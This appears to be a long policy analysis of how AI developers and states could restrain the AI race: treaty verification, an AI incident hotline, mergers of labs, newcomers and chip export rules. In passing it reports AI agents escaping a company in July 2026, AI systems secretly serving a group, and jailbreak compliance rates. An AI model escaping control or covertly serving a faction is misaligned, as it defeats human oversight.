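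Even so, only India, Pakistan and North Korea are known to have set off nuclear explosions in the quarter-century after the treaty opened for signature. More than 300 monitoring stations can detect signs of a test. The largest powers also had little need for more tests. The United States had already carried out more than 1,000, compared with 45 for China and one for India. The countries with the most testing experience therefore gave up the least under the ban, which was one of India's objections to it. States observed a rule that never became law mainly because they could detect violations and because the countries best able to violate it gave up little by complying.

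### What AI developers could count

Amodei compares a "speed limit" on AI systems that build improved versions of themselves to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each country able to deter the other, as Huamani and Chan reported. He argues that slowing from an extremely fast pace to a somewhat fast one would give up little strategic advantage. Of the agreements with China that he considers, the easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, and the next easiest would require testing models before release. The speed limit would be harder than either, and slowing AI development as a whole would be the hardest.

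The nuclear comparison works if both sides mainly fear losing control of self-improving AI and expect to keep their relative positions. It works less well if either side expects the first to reach superintelligence to dominate the other. Countries could tolerate missile limits because they could estimate roughly how many missiles they needed to retaliate, but nobody knows how much AI a country needs to be safe from a rival that has more.

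A treaty also needs something that inspectors can count. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that tests of what AI systems can do are imprecise, so rivals could reach different conclusions about who is ahead. Under New START, an inspector could count the warheads on a missile, but an inspector who looks at a trained model sees a file of numbers that a company can copy in minutes.

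Chips are easier to count than AI capabilities. In a 2025 study, Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ways states could verify AI agreements, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. They concluded that states could eventually check large-scale development with these methods, but that many of the tools do not exist yet or have not been rigorously tested. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI could itself help monitor arms control agreements. That would be useful only if both sides trusted the AI.

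A limit on computing power would also lose its effect faster than a limit on missiles. If researchers learned each year to get the same result with a third of the computing power, then after two years a developer obeying a fixed cap could train a model that would originally have needed nine times the cap. The superpowers similarly got around SALT I, which limited launchers but not warheads, by putting several warheads on each missile, and both added thousands of warheads during the 1970s. An AI treaty that capped training might push developers towards more efficient methods or longer use of computing power after training, as the Washington treaty pushed navies towards cruisers.

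The choice of what to count would also affect how unequal the parties look. By Parrack's estimate, the United States has nine times as much computing power for AI as China, so an equal cap at China's level would require the United States to give up 89 percent of its computing power. The two are much closer when measured in months of progress, and an equal limit on pace would require both to slow down by the same proportion. Lewis's proposal works on paper because it uses the measure by which three unequal arsenals look alike. American negotiators might look for a similar measure for AI, but China could object that an equal pace leaves the American advantage in chips untouched.

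Deterrence, another idea from nuclear strategy, relies on threats instead of agreed limits. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states could deter one another from seizing dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that came close. The victim of sabotage can be fairly sure who did it and whom to bargain with if there are only two states, but may not know if there are three or more. With more states, each may also wait for another to take the risk of sabotaging a project. Attribution is less of a problem for nuclear deterrence because a missile's flight path usually shows where it came from.

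### Companies and states

The governments that signed nuclear treaties owned the weapons they limited. An American missile manufacturer could not deploy a hundred more missiles to match a competitor. AI companies own their models and compete for customers inside each country, so a limit reduces company sales as well as national military advantage. Amodei describes a world with a sizable number of actors able to build powerful AI.

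A treaty between the United States and China would have only two signatories, but each government would still have to control its own companies. If each country had five frontier developers, and each developer had an independent 5 percent chance of secretly breaking the rules, the chance of at least one violation would be about 40 percent. The government responsible for the violator would then have to convince the other that it had not ordered or tolerated the breach. But a government can fine a company or shut down its data centre, whereas no authority could do this to the Soviet Union. Competing companies would also have a reason to report one another.

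The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows that states can extend a treaty to private industry. Its 193 members let international inspectors into commercial chemical plants that handle materials usable in weapons. The inspectors mostly check whether a plant makes what its owner has declared, and they do not limit how fast the company develops new products. Inspection of AI companies could follow this model, but limiting how fast they develop AI would intrude much further into their business.

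### The incident hotline

The United States and China have begun with communication instead of limits. On September 20, 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. He kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Trump and Xi agreed to a channel for reporting such incidents during Xi's state visit of September 23 to 25, Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports. They also set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The two governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), were nearly identical, except that the White House used Trump's term "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI". Amodei welcomed the channel in his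 November essay.

The United States and the Soviet Union opened a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown that messages between their leaders could take hours to arrive. They agreed on their first limits on long-range missiles nine years later. A hotline is easy for unequal rivals to accept because neither has to give up weapons or chips, or slow its AI development. It can prevent one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, which is a real danger if AI agents escape from a company in one country and break into computers in the other.

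Leaders on the Cold War hotline could speak for their own armed forces. When OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, an American official could have warned Beijing only after the company had noticed the escape, understood it and told the government. A Chinese official would depend on Alibaba or DeepSeek in the same way.

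## Would fewer, larger developers find restraint easier?

If some AI developers merged, there would be fewer companies to persuade and watch, and each would bear more of the harm it caused. But the remaining companies might be more unequal, better funded and harder for outsiders to check.

### What a merger solves

Suppose three of the five developers in the game where efforts add up merge into one company. Before the merger, each of the three gave up 1 by restraining itself and got back 0.4. The merged company collects the benefit for all three of its divisions, so it gets back 1.2 for every 1 it gives up. It therefore restrains all three divisions without needing an agreement, inspections or trust in its rivals.

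This works only for harm that falls on developers. Suppose a disaster would do 10 units of harm to the five developers combined and 90 to the public. One of five equal developers would bear 2 percent of the harm, and the merged company would bear 6 percent. A company that had absorbed all its rivals would still bear only 10 percent, so it would need liability or regulation to make it as careful as the public would like.

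A merger also removes one legal problem. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act covers agreements between separate firms, so a merged company can set one pace for all its divisions. But the Clayton Act prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and a merger of leading AI developers would be an obvious target.

With fewer developers, inspectors would have fewer companies to visit, but they might be less independent. Karpf argues that evaluators embedded in AI companies will either earn as much as the engineers beside them, funded by the company's own backers, or earn far less and eventually apply for jobs there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the fraudulent energy company Enron, and thinks such monitoring fails unless a government enforces it. The fewer developers there are, the fewer other employers an evaluator can turn to after criticizing one.

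Consolidation could also produce a larger lead. Under the square-root rule that fits Parrack's estimates, a company that tripled its computing power through a merger would do research about 1.7 times as fast. After a year it would be almost nine months ahead of a rival that had been level with it, and it could spend those months on safety. But it would also have reached that level of capability almost nine months early, so the pause would only make up for the time lost through the merger. This could still be worthwhile if, as Amodei thinks, researchers learn more from a pause when their models are more capable.

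### Five equal developers or one large and two small

The table compares five equal developers with the three that remain after the merger, one of which is three times as large as each of the others. Each developer has an independent 10 percent chance of refusing restraint whatever the terms. The discount factors come from the models of price competition. Those that limit capacity assume capacity for 120 customers in a market of 100.

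| | Five equal developers | One large, two small |
|---|---|---|
| Share of development under restraint without an agreement | 0% | 60% |
| Chance that at least one developer refuses | 41% | 27% |
| Chance that refusals leave no worthwhile group | 0.9% | 10% |
| Confidence needed in each rival if all must restrain (benefit twice the cost) | 84% | 71% |
| Critical discount factor, unlimited capacity | 0.80 | 0.80 |
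| Critical discount factor, limited capacity | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Small developer's payoff without an agreement | 0 | 1.2 |
| Small developer's payoff if all restrain | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The merger leaves fewer possible holdouts and less doubt about what rivals will do, but it makes restraint depend much more on one company. Among five equal developers, three would have to refuse before the rest had no reason to restrain themselves. After the merger, a refusal by the large company is enough, because the two small ones cannot form a worthwhile group on their own.

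A cartel would be no easier to keep together. With unlimited capacity, each small firm still has a fifth of the market and is as tempted to cheat as before. With limited capacity, the large firm would keep 52 of the 100 customers in a price war, compared with 60 under the agreement, so the threat of a price war would do little to stop it from breaking the agreement.

The last two rows show why restraint by everyone becomes harder. Five equal developers that care enough about the future can hold each other to full restraint, because each would otherwise fall from 1 to 0. After the merger, the large company restrains itself anyway, and a small developer gets 1.2 by free-riding but only 1 by joining. The large company could threaten to race unless the others joined, but carrying out the threat would hurt it too. Five equal developers can therefore gain a total of 5 or nothing, whereas the three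 unequal ones are likely to gain a total of 3 and stay there.

The large company could get past this point by paying the small developers to restrain themselves. If it gave each of them 0.7, it would end with 1.6 instead of 0.6, and each small developer would end with 1.7 instead of 1.2. Carraro and Siniscalco found that such payments fail when the payers would rather leave the agreement and free-ride. A merged company would not be tempted to do this. But antitrust authorities would probably object to a dominant firm paying its competitors to slow down.

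### Two strong rivals

Two well-funded developers may each race harder than any of five smaller ones. In the economist Gordon Tullock's standard model of contests, each firm's chance of winning a prize equals its share of total spending. If the prize is worth 100, each of five equal firms spends 16, for a total of 80, while each of two spends 25, for a total of 50. Two firms are therefore safer than five if the danger grows with the total amount of risky work, but more dangerous if it depends on the fastest developer's speed, as the danger of losing control of AI probably does.

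The rivalry between the two strongest American start-ups fits this pattern. According to Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), the boom in generative AI might not have come so quickly without it. This is only one case, and Google and others were also spending heavily at the time. But in laboratory experiments, pairs coordinate far better than larger groups, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, two teams are usually safer than five. Cutting the field to two developers would make an agreement more likely, but the race could be faster if they failed to reach one.

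### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

Developers can also consolidate if one drops out of the race. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. The company would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

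If OpenAI had kept this promise, one fewer developer would have been racing, and the leader would have gained OpenAI's staff and chips, giving it a longer lead to use for safety work. Losing would also have been less bad for OpenAI if it shared in the winner's success. But OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival was safety-conscious and close to success, and a company nearly level with its main competitor can always argue that nobody is about to get there first. The charter also gave no rule for choosing between two rivals that both qualified.

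*Planning for AGI and beyond*, a 2023 OpenAI essay, still cited the clause as part of a structure meant to give the company good incentives. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) left it out. Altman wrote only that he expected periods when OpenAI would have to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. Euronews (2026) reported this as the end of OpenAI's willingness to step aside. The 2018 charter was still on the company's website in June, so the promise's formal status is unclear, but OpenAI no longer acts as if it expects to carry it out.

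The newer wording would require a smaller sacrifice from OpenAI, which would collaborate for a period rather than give up the race. It could apply more widely, though, because OpenAI wouldn't have to be losing. Altman has also given a reason to avoid consolidation. On his blog he compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and said the only solution was for nobody to have the ring. The argument is serious, but it is also convenient for a company that would rather not yield to a competitor.

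After dismissing Altman in November 2023, OpenAI's board asked Amodei to replace him and discussed a merger with Anthropic, the rival best placed to invoke the clause. Amodei declined both, according to 新智元's *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026), which credits Reuters. The board made this approach because of a leadership crisis, and neither company was then close to AGI.

### One Western project

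In October 2026, Altman returned to the idea of merging the leading labs. He told OpenAI's staff about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely, as The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* first reported. Under one, which he called the "Demis plan" after Demis Hassabis, the main labs would merge or channel their research through one body, which would supply new models to cooperating countries. He seemed to favour another, an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

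In the "Eliezer plan", named after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the first company whose AI could improve itself would use its new wealth to deprive all others of computing power. Altman called this plan terrible. He also told staff that OpenAI had to decide within a year which path to promote, but for now could not give up its competitive position to rivals, according to 龙, in *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*. In a merger, the leading companies would have to give up that position.

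Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would happen if Western countries combined their AGI efforts. It finds the overall effect very unclear, but tentatively concludes that a single project would do more harm than good.

The strongest argument for a single project is that it would end the race between Western companies. Forethought thinks the gain might be modest, because teams inside the project could still compete and governments could regulate separate companies instead. Rivalry also helps safety in some ways, because competitors have reasons to look for faults in each other's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

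A project without competitors loses these outside checks on its judgment. In the earlier model of misjudged risks, letting one developer decide for all five prevented most of the harmful steps they would have taken if each had decided alone, but a majority vote prevented even more. A merged project could do as well as the vote only if its teams kept forming their own views and its leaders listened to them.

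By merging, American developers might gain a longer lead over China and feel able to slow down later, but China might respond by merging its own developers. Suppose each country has three equal labs, and an American lab has 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese one. By the square-root rule, the American lab works 1.9 times as fast. If only the Americans pool their computing power, their project works 3.2 times as fast as a Chinese lab. If both countries pool theirs, the American project is again 1.9 times as fast as the Chinese one, and both work 1.7 times as fast as the separate labs did. Forethought adds that China might try harder to steal American models or even blockade Taiwan, and that politicians who had created a project to beat China would find it hard to pause at the crucial moment.

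A merger would also affect how easily China or anyone else could steal the leader's model. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could get the government's best protection. But it would attract stronger and earlier attacks, and a very large project might have as many people and buildings to guard as several smaller ones. If the government can protect several companies equally well, security is not a reason to merge them.

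Forethought's main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. Customers would have worse access to advanced AI without companies competing to sell it, and the project would work more closely with the government than any single company does now. Fewer outsiders would have the skill to notice wrongdoing, such as AI systems that secretly serve a particular person or group. The project could have oversight rules and let other firms sell its models, but its leaders could abandon those measures more easily than a company can ignore a competitor. Researchers who were dismissed would also have no rival lab to join, as they do now. 龙 reports, for example, that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for improperly sharing information with outside organizations.

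Critics have replied that Forethought considers racing but not the number of attempts. If every project that builds AGI has some chance of getting it catastrophically wrong, more projects mean more chances of disaster. This is a good argument for fewer projects if each makes one attempt, but a single project that trains ten generations of models also takes ten risks. Other critics expect a merged project to be bureaucratic enough to slow AI down a lot. That slowdown would not require an agreement between companies, but China would not have to slow down.

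The weight these arguments deserve depends partly on how likely AI is to escape human control. Suppose a merger removed a fifth of that risk but added 3 percentage points to the risk that a small group seizes power permanently, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the chance of losing control were 10 percent, the merger would remove 2 points of risk and add 3. It would reduce the total risk only if that chance were above 15 percent. Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent and accepts that a much higher estimate could reverse its conclusion.

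Evidence could settle some of the other disagreements. Forethought would be more favourable to a single project if regulation failed to restrain competing companies, if China lacked the chips to respond, if only one project could be made secure enough, or if someone designed checks that a very powerful project could not evade. By late 2026 the companies had accepted voluntary audits but no binding limit on pace, which is some evidence that regulation was failing to restrain them. American labs also did not need to merge to stay ahead of Chinese ones.

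Forethought also suggests compromises between one project and many. A central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models close to the best available with companies that would adapt and sell them. Alternatively, separate companies could continue but need a central body's approval to train a significantly more capable model. The second arrangement seems better suited to restraint because it would address the pace of development directly and keep several organizations able to check one another.

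### An international laboratory

A joint Western project would leave the race with China in place, whereas an international one could include China. According to 新智元, Hassabis proposed something similar about a decade ago, based on CERN, the European physics laboratory that several countries founded. Altman's version goes further because it would merge the companies' own research. More recently, Hassabis has promoted an industry body that would leave the companies separate, modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers.

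Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers whether governments should develop AGI together and what the best feasible joint project would look like. Forethought describes most of the series as unfinished. One contributor tentatively thinks an international project would be feasible and desirable, and has drafted a treaty for it, so Forethought's doubts about a Western project do not imply opposition to all joint projects.

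An international laboratory would share the benefits of AI as well as the work of developing it. China objects to agreements that lock it into second place, and part-ownership of the leading project would address that objection better than a limit on its own companies would. A government that wanted to misuse the result would also need the consent of other governments. But the United States would have to share a technology in which it leads, and each member could learn enough to restart its own program if the project broke up.

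The comparison with CERN is weak in one respect: physicists elsewhere could keep working without endangering CERN, but a joint AI laboratory would end the race only if its members closed or limited their own frontier projects. Otherwise, it would be one more competitor. Members would therefore still need the inspections and penalties that a treaty between separate developers requires, at least until nobody outside the project could catch up.

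### Mergers so far

The largest merger of 2026 did not reduce the number of frontier developers, but gave a struggling one the means to keep competing. On February 2, Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, acquired his AI company, xAI, creating a business worth $1.25 trillion. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) reported that xAI had billions of dollars in debt and little revenue, and that regulators were investigating its chatbot, Grok, over sexualized images. Musk wanted to strengthen xAI against the leading labs, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

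By mid-February, half of xAI's original founders had left and SpaceX was reorganizing its AI division around products, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Consolidates xAI Operations Amid Co-Founder Departures and Cultural Realignment* (2026). In July, the division was preparing a model with Cursor, which makes AI coding software, to compete with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin's *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* (2026).

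The merged company has shown some signs of greater caution, but the merger probably did not cause them. In September it released Grok 4.7 with what Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, described as safety improvements. Musk also endorsed Amodei's call for pacing that month, and his company signed the White House accord. But Musk had warned about AI for years before the merger, and other companies endorsed pacing and signed the accord without merging.

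Google had a similar purpose in an earlier merger, when it combined its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in 2023. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said this would speed up the company's progress. Both mergers joined laboratories that already had the same owner or controlling figure. Neither removed an independent rival, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if Anthropic and OpenAI merged.

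Further deals may enlarge companies without changing this. Parekh (2026) reports in *'The Fix Is In' in AI. Musk, Nvidia, OpenAI & AI Agents* that by October, Tesla and SpaceX had set up committees to discuss a merger, and that OpenAI was bringing its models to Google's cloud service, where customers could already use Anthropic's. Google can now profit when its competitors' models sell well, which may make losing to them less damaging. But it profits from more use of AI, so the arrangement gives it no reason to want a slowdown.

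The leading labs have gone further towards shared rules than towards shared ownership. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic plan to open a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, 龙 reports. It would support the evaluators embedded in each company and standardize incident reporting, but the three disagree about whether it should test models itself. In November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that labs agree to limit how capable superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Both plans depend on separate companies keeping an agreement, a problem that a merger would avoid.

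## What does the entry of new developers do to restraint?

New developers can undermine a slowdown even if every existing developer keeps to it. Levenstein and Suslow found that newcomers were a bigger problem for real cartels than cheating, partly because a market becomes more attractive to enter when the firms in it hold back. A slowdown among today's AI developers could likewise attract a new rival and collapse as a result.

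In the earlier model of quantity competition, five firms earn 20 each per period if they restrict output together and 11.1 each if they compete. Suppose a sixth firm can enter at a cost of 10 per period. If the five compete, the sixth would earn 8.2 before that cost, so it stays out. If they keep restricting output, it would earn 25 before that cost, so it enters. Its sales lower the price, and each of the five then earns only 10, less than the 11.1 they would earn without an agreement. They could drive the newcomer out by competing again, but that would end the agreement. The sixth firm would enter in either case if the entry cost were below 8.2, and would stay out in either case if it were above 25.

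AI developers that slow down improve their models more slowly but don't limit their sales. If they moved computing power from research to serving customers, they might even cut prices, which would make it harder for a newcomer to support itself through ordinary sales. The newcomer's main reward would be the chance to catch up with them and overtake them.

How long a newcomer takes to catch up depends on its speed. Suppose it starts 24 months of full-speed progress behind the leaders. It might work faster than they did, because it can copy what worked for them.

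| Speed of existing developers | Months to catch up at the leaders' old speed | Months to catch up at 1.25 times that speed |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Never | 96 |
| Three-quarters | 96 | 48 |
| Half | 48 | 32 |

If research costs the faster newcomer $10 billion a year, halving the leaders' speed cuts the cost of catching up from $80 billion to about $27 billion. But its investors would have to expect the slowdown to last almost three years. In a one-year slowdown, the newcomer would close only nine months of its 24-month gap. A developer that started six months behind and worked at the newcomer's speed would catch up in eight months. A short slowdown is therefore more likely to help an existing laggard catch up than to attract a new company.

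The leaders would also keep their chips and staff, so they could speed up again as a newcomer approached. The economist Michael Spence argued in 1977 that firms can deter entry by holding spare capacity that they would use against a newcomer. The leaders' spare capacity could protect a slowdown in the same way, but if a newcomer entered anyway, using that capacity would restart the race.

### How many developers are near the frontier

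About three developers were near the frontier in late 2026, roughly as many as in 2023, although the number rose and fell in between. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines the results of several tests into an index. One way to count frontier developers is to include every developer whose best model scores within eight points of the leader's on this index. Four developers met this standard on July 17, according to the scores in the company's *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026): Anthropic (60), OpenAI (59), Moonshot (57) and SpaceXAI (54). Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, were nine points behind Anthropic.

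When Artificial Analysis (2026) published a new version of its index on October 27, three companies were in front: Anthropic (58), OpenAI (57) and Google (50). Moonshot's newest model scored 46. The tests had changed, so the July and October scores are not directly comparable. But a separate index from the research group Epoch AI also put Google close behind the other two that month, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The same three companies were still in front after new models were released in November.

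Artificial Analysis reports that for most of the time since late 2022, only one or two developers held the top of its index at once. Epoch AI has also counted models trained with more than 10^25 calculations. The 2023 models it names as passing this threshold came from three developers: OpenAI (GPT-4), Google (Gemini Ultra) and the start-up Inflection AI (Inflection-2). The criteria differ, so the comparison with 2026 is rough.

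The members of the leading group have changed more than its size. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, while Anthropic, founded in 2021, went on to take the lead. There are also more developers close behind the leaders. In the third quarter of 2025, Artificial Analysis put more than a dozen developers, most of them Chinese, only months behind the top four. An agreement among three companies could cover the frontier in 2026, but it would leave out many more companies able to catch up than an agreement in 2023 would have.

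### The cost of reaching the frontier

Poleg's *The price of the frontier* reports, using Epoch AI's data, that the most expensive training run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as in 2023. In 2024, Epoch AI projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, too much for all but the best-funded organizations.

A developer spends far more on the experiments that precede a successful training run than on the run itself. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, and only a tenth of that on the final training of models it released. Developers also pay for the computing power to serve customers. According to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You), Anthropic spent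 nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Few investors could finance a newcomer on this scale. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic lost $23.3 billion in that quarter on revenue of $17 billion, and expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years. Chinese companies have much less income to draw on. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that the six largest Chinese AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

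Well-known founders have raised large sums but remained far from the frontier. Ineffable Intelligence, which the former DeepMind researcher David Silver founded in late 2025, raised $1.1 billion, enough to cover about ten days of Anthropic's spending on computing power. Thinking Machines Lab's best models scored 25 and 26 on Artificial Analysis' index in October, when the top five scored 54 to 58, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. FutureSearch gives another start-up, Reflection AI, a 10% chance of reaching the frontier by June 2028 and a 50% chance by October 2031. These forecasts are rough, but if they are close to right, a slowdown of a year or two would end before any of these companies could reach the frontier and break it.

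### Shortcuts for newcomers

A newcomer can avoid some of these costs by learning from the leaders. If it could copy everything OpenAI discovered in 2024 and pay only for the final training, it would need about $500 million instead of $5 billion. Denain and Wu looked for such savings in the accounts of two Chinese companies. A company that skips experiments should spend a larger share of its research computing on final training. MiniMax spent 23 percent and Z.ai 12 percent, compared with OpenAI's 10 percent. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because only MiniMax's share was much higher than OpenAI's.

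A newcomer's simplest shortcut is to download the published weights of a capable model and continue training it. Private weights can also be stolen or leaked. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but they leaked online within about a week.

A developer can distill a rival's model using only its answers. OpenAI and Anthropic have made this harder, and their safeguards were part of the reason Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, according to Reuters' sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). Moonshot responded by distilling Google and Meta models instead, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). A newcomer can learn from whichever strong model is least protected, so no developer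 can stop distillation alone. Developers that agreed to slow down would have good reason to agree on safeguards against distillation too.

Newcomers can also rent computing power instead of buying chips. Moonshot relied on Nvidia chips in foreign data centres to develop Kimi K3, which put the company third on Artificial Analysis' index in July, according to a report by The Information summarized in KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). American export rules had restricted sales of such chips to China, but Moonshot could use them without importing any.

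### The November chip rule

The United States moved to close this route on November 19, 2026. Under the new rule, suppliers of advanced American chips need a licence if they know a data centre will use the chips to provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports, said the rule should keep companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

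The threshold is low compared with what a frontier model needs. A cluster of 750 H100s would take about 15 months to perform 10^25 calculations, the level that GPT-4 passed in 2023, and 12 years to perform ten times as many. These figures assume that the chips run at 35 percent of their top speed, the upper end of the range Denain and Wu use for the main stage of training. Splitting the work among several sites would not necessarily help, because the threshold also applies to data centres that operate together as a linked system (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

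Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses foreign computing power entirely, according to Reuters' sources. KIberblick calculates that Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, would then arrive in mid-2027. If Moonshot's progress slowed by half along with its releases, American developers could also slow by half and keep their lead over it. The company's expected slowdown has not yet been observed. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence, and BIS could grant some of these licences.

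The US has also loosened some restrictions. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had made it easier to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The November rule also repealed most of a 2025 regulation that included controls on exporting model weights. Smuggling weakens the restrictions further. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved about $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia.

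### Newcomers that stay behind

A newcomer that never reaches the frontier can still limit how long the leaders can hold back. If three leaders have agreed to pause and the nearest outsider is seven months behind, they can pause for up to seven months without losing their lead. A newcomer four months behind would cut that limit to four months, while one ten months behind would not change it at first.

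The more distant followers matter once the leaders try to enlarge the agreement. If the nearest outsider is seven months behind and the next is eight months behind, persuading the nearest to join gains the leaders only one extra month. If the next is two years behind, it gains them 17 months. Each new member is therefore less valuable when the followers are close together, even if none of them is dangerous enough to cause a loss of control.

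Followers can also do other kinds of harm. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, hacked six versions of the Firefox browser in a controlled test for about $1,000 each. It worked out the flaws from fixes that had not yet reached users. Frontier models can presumably do more damage, but criminals can download GLM-5.3, and they would still have it if Anthropic or OpenAI slowed down.

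New developers may also be less careful. Anthropic wrote in May that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results by the previous year. It also cited a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests that used a common trick for evading safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison, and a lab that publishes fewer tests may not run fewer. The difference in compliance is still too large to dismiss, though it concerns misuse by customers rather than the danger of losing control of AI.

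### Do safety rules protect incumbents?

A slowdown that bound only today's leaders would raise the reward for entering, so its rules would probably need to apply to newcomers too. Critics see such rules as a way for leaders to keep competitors out. Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser, argues this in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), a response to Amodei's call in June for a federal power to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests.

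Miller argues that only rich companies could afford the tests, and that a ten-person start-up could not cope with complicated compliance rules that Anthropic has the staff to follow. He says limits on open models would push smaller developers out of the market and leave their customers dependent on companies like Anthropic. He compares this to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that no generic drug could reach the market. Rules made to fit Anthropic's size, he writes, "are not public protections" but "barriers to entry". He also expects the next breakthroughs to come from small developers without such burdens.

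Lawmakers can exempt small developers from regulation, but compliance costs can still weigh more heavily on mid-sized companies than on the largest ones. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, applies only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, and it places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A ten-person start-up is far below both thresholds. For a mid-sized company that is covered, the burden could be substantial. If compliance cost $20 million a year, that would equal 0.05 percent of Anthropic's spending on computing power at its current rate, but 14 percent of the $141 million that MiniMax spent in a year on computing power for research.

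What a rule restricts also affects whether it favours incumbents. A limit on the pace of frontier development binds the leaders first and lets everyone else catch up, so it is a poor way to protect a lead. Mandatory tests and limits on publishing weights fit Miller's description better, because they can burden trailing companies more. A single rule may both protect the public and enrich incumbents, so we can't judge whether it is worth having from Amodei's motives.

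Third, Miller criticises export controls on chips, which he says have led China to build a fierce competitor to the American chip industry. Anthropic replies that China's main investment programmes began years before the controls. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Those figures suggest that the controls will keep working for the next year or so, but they are of little use for predicting the 2030s, when a Chinese chip industry that grew partly because of the controls could make them useless.

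### Newcomers that might help

Some newcomers have entered the race to make it safer. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to put humanity's interests first, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic with a stronger emphasis on safety. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, has gone furthest in avoiding commercial pressure. According to FutureSearch, it had released no models, papers or products by October 2026. A company that releases nothing puts little visible pressure on its rivals to hurry, but it also gives them no safety methods to copy.

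Amodei believes a careful developer can improve the whole industry through what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts responsible practices that help it attract staff, customers and good publicity, and its rivals copy them to keep up. In his November essay, he distinguishes this from hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of some practice to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

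This mechanism is plausible because AI companies compete fiercely for researchers. But Amodei does not name the practices or the companies, or say how often interest led to a change. Public events offer some support. Anthropic published a policy linking stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within eight months. In 2026 Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in admitting embedded evaluators. Neither case proves that Anthropic caused the change, since governments were also asking for safety policies in 2023 and OpenAI had its own security failures to answer for in 2026.

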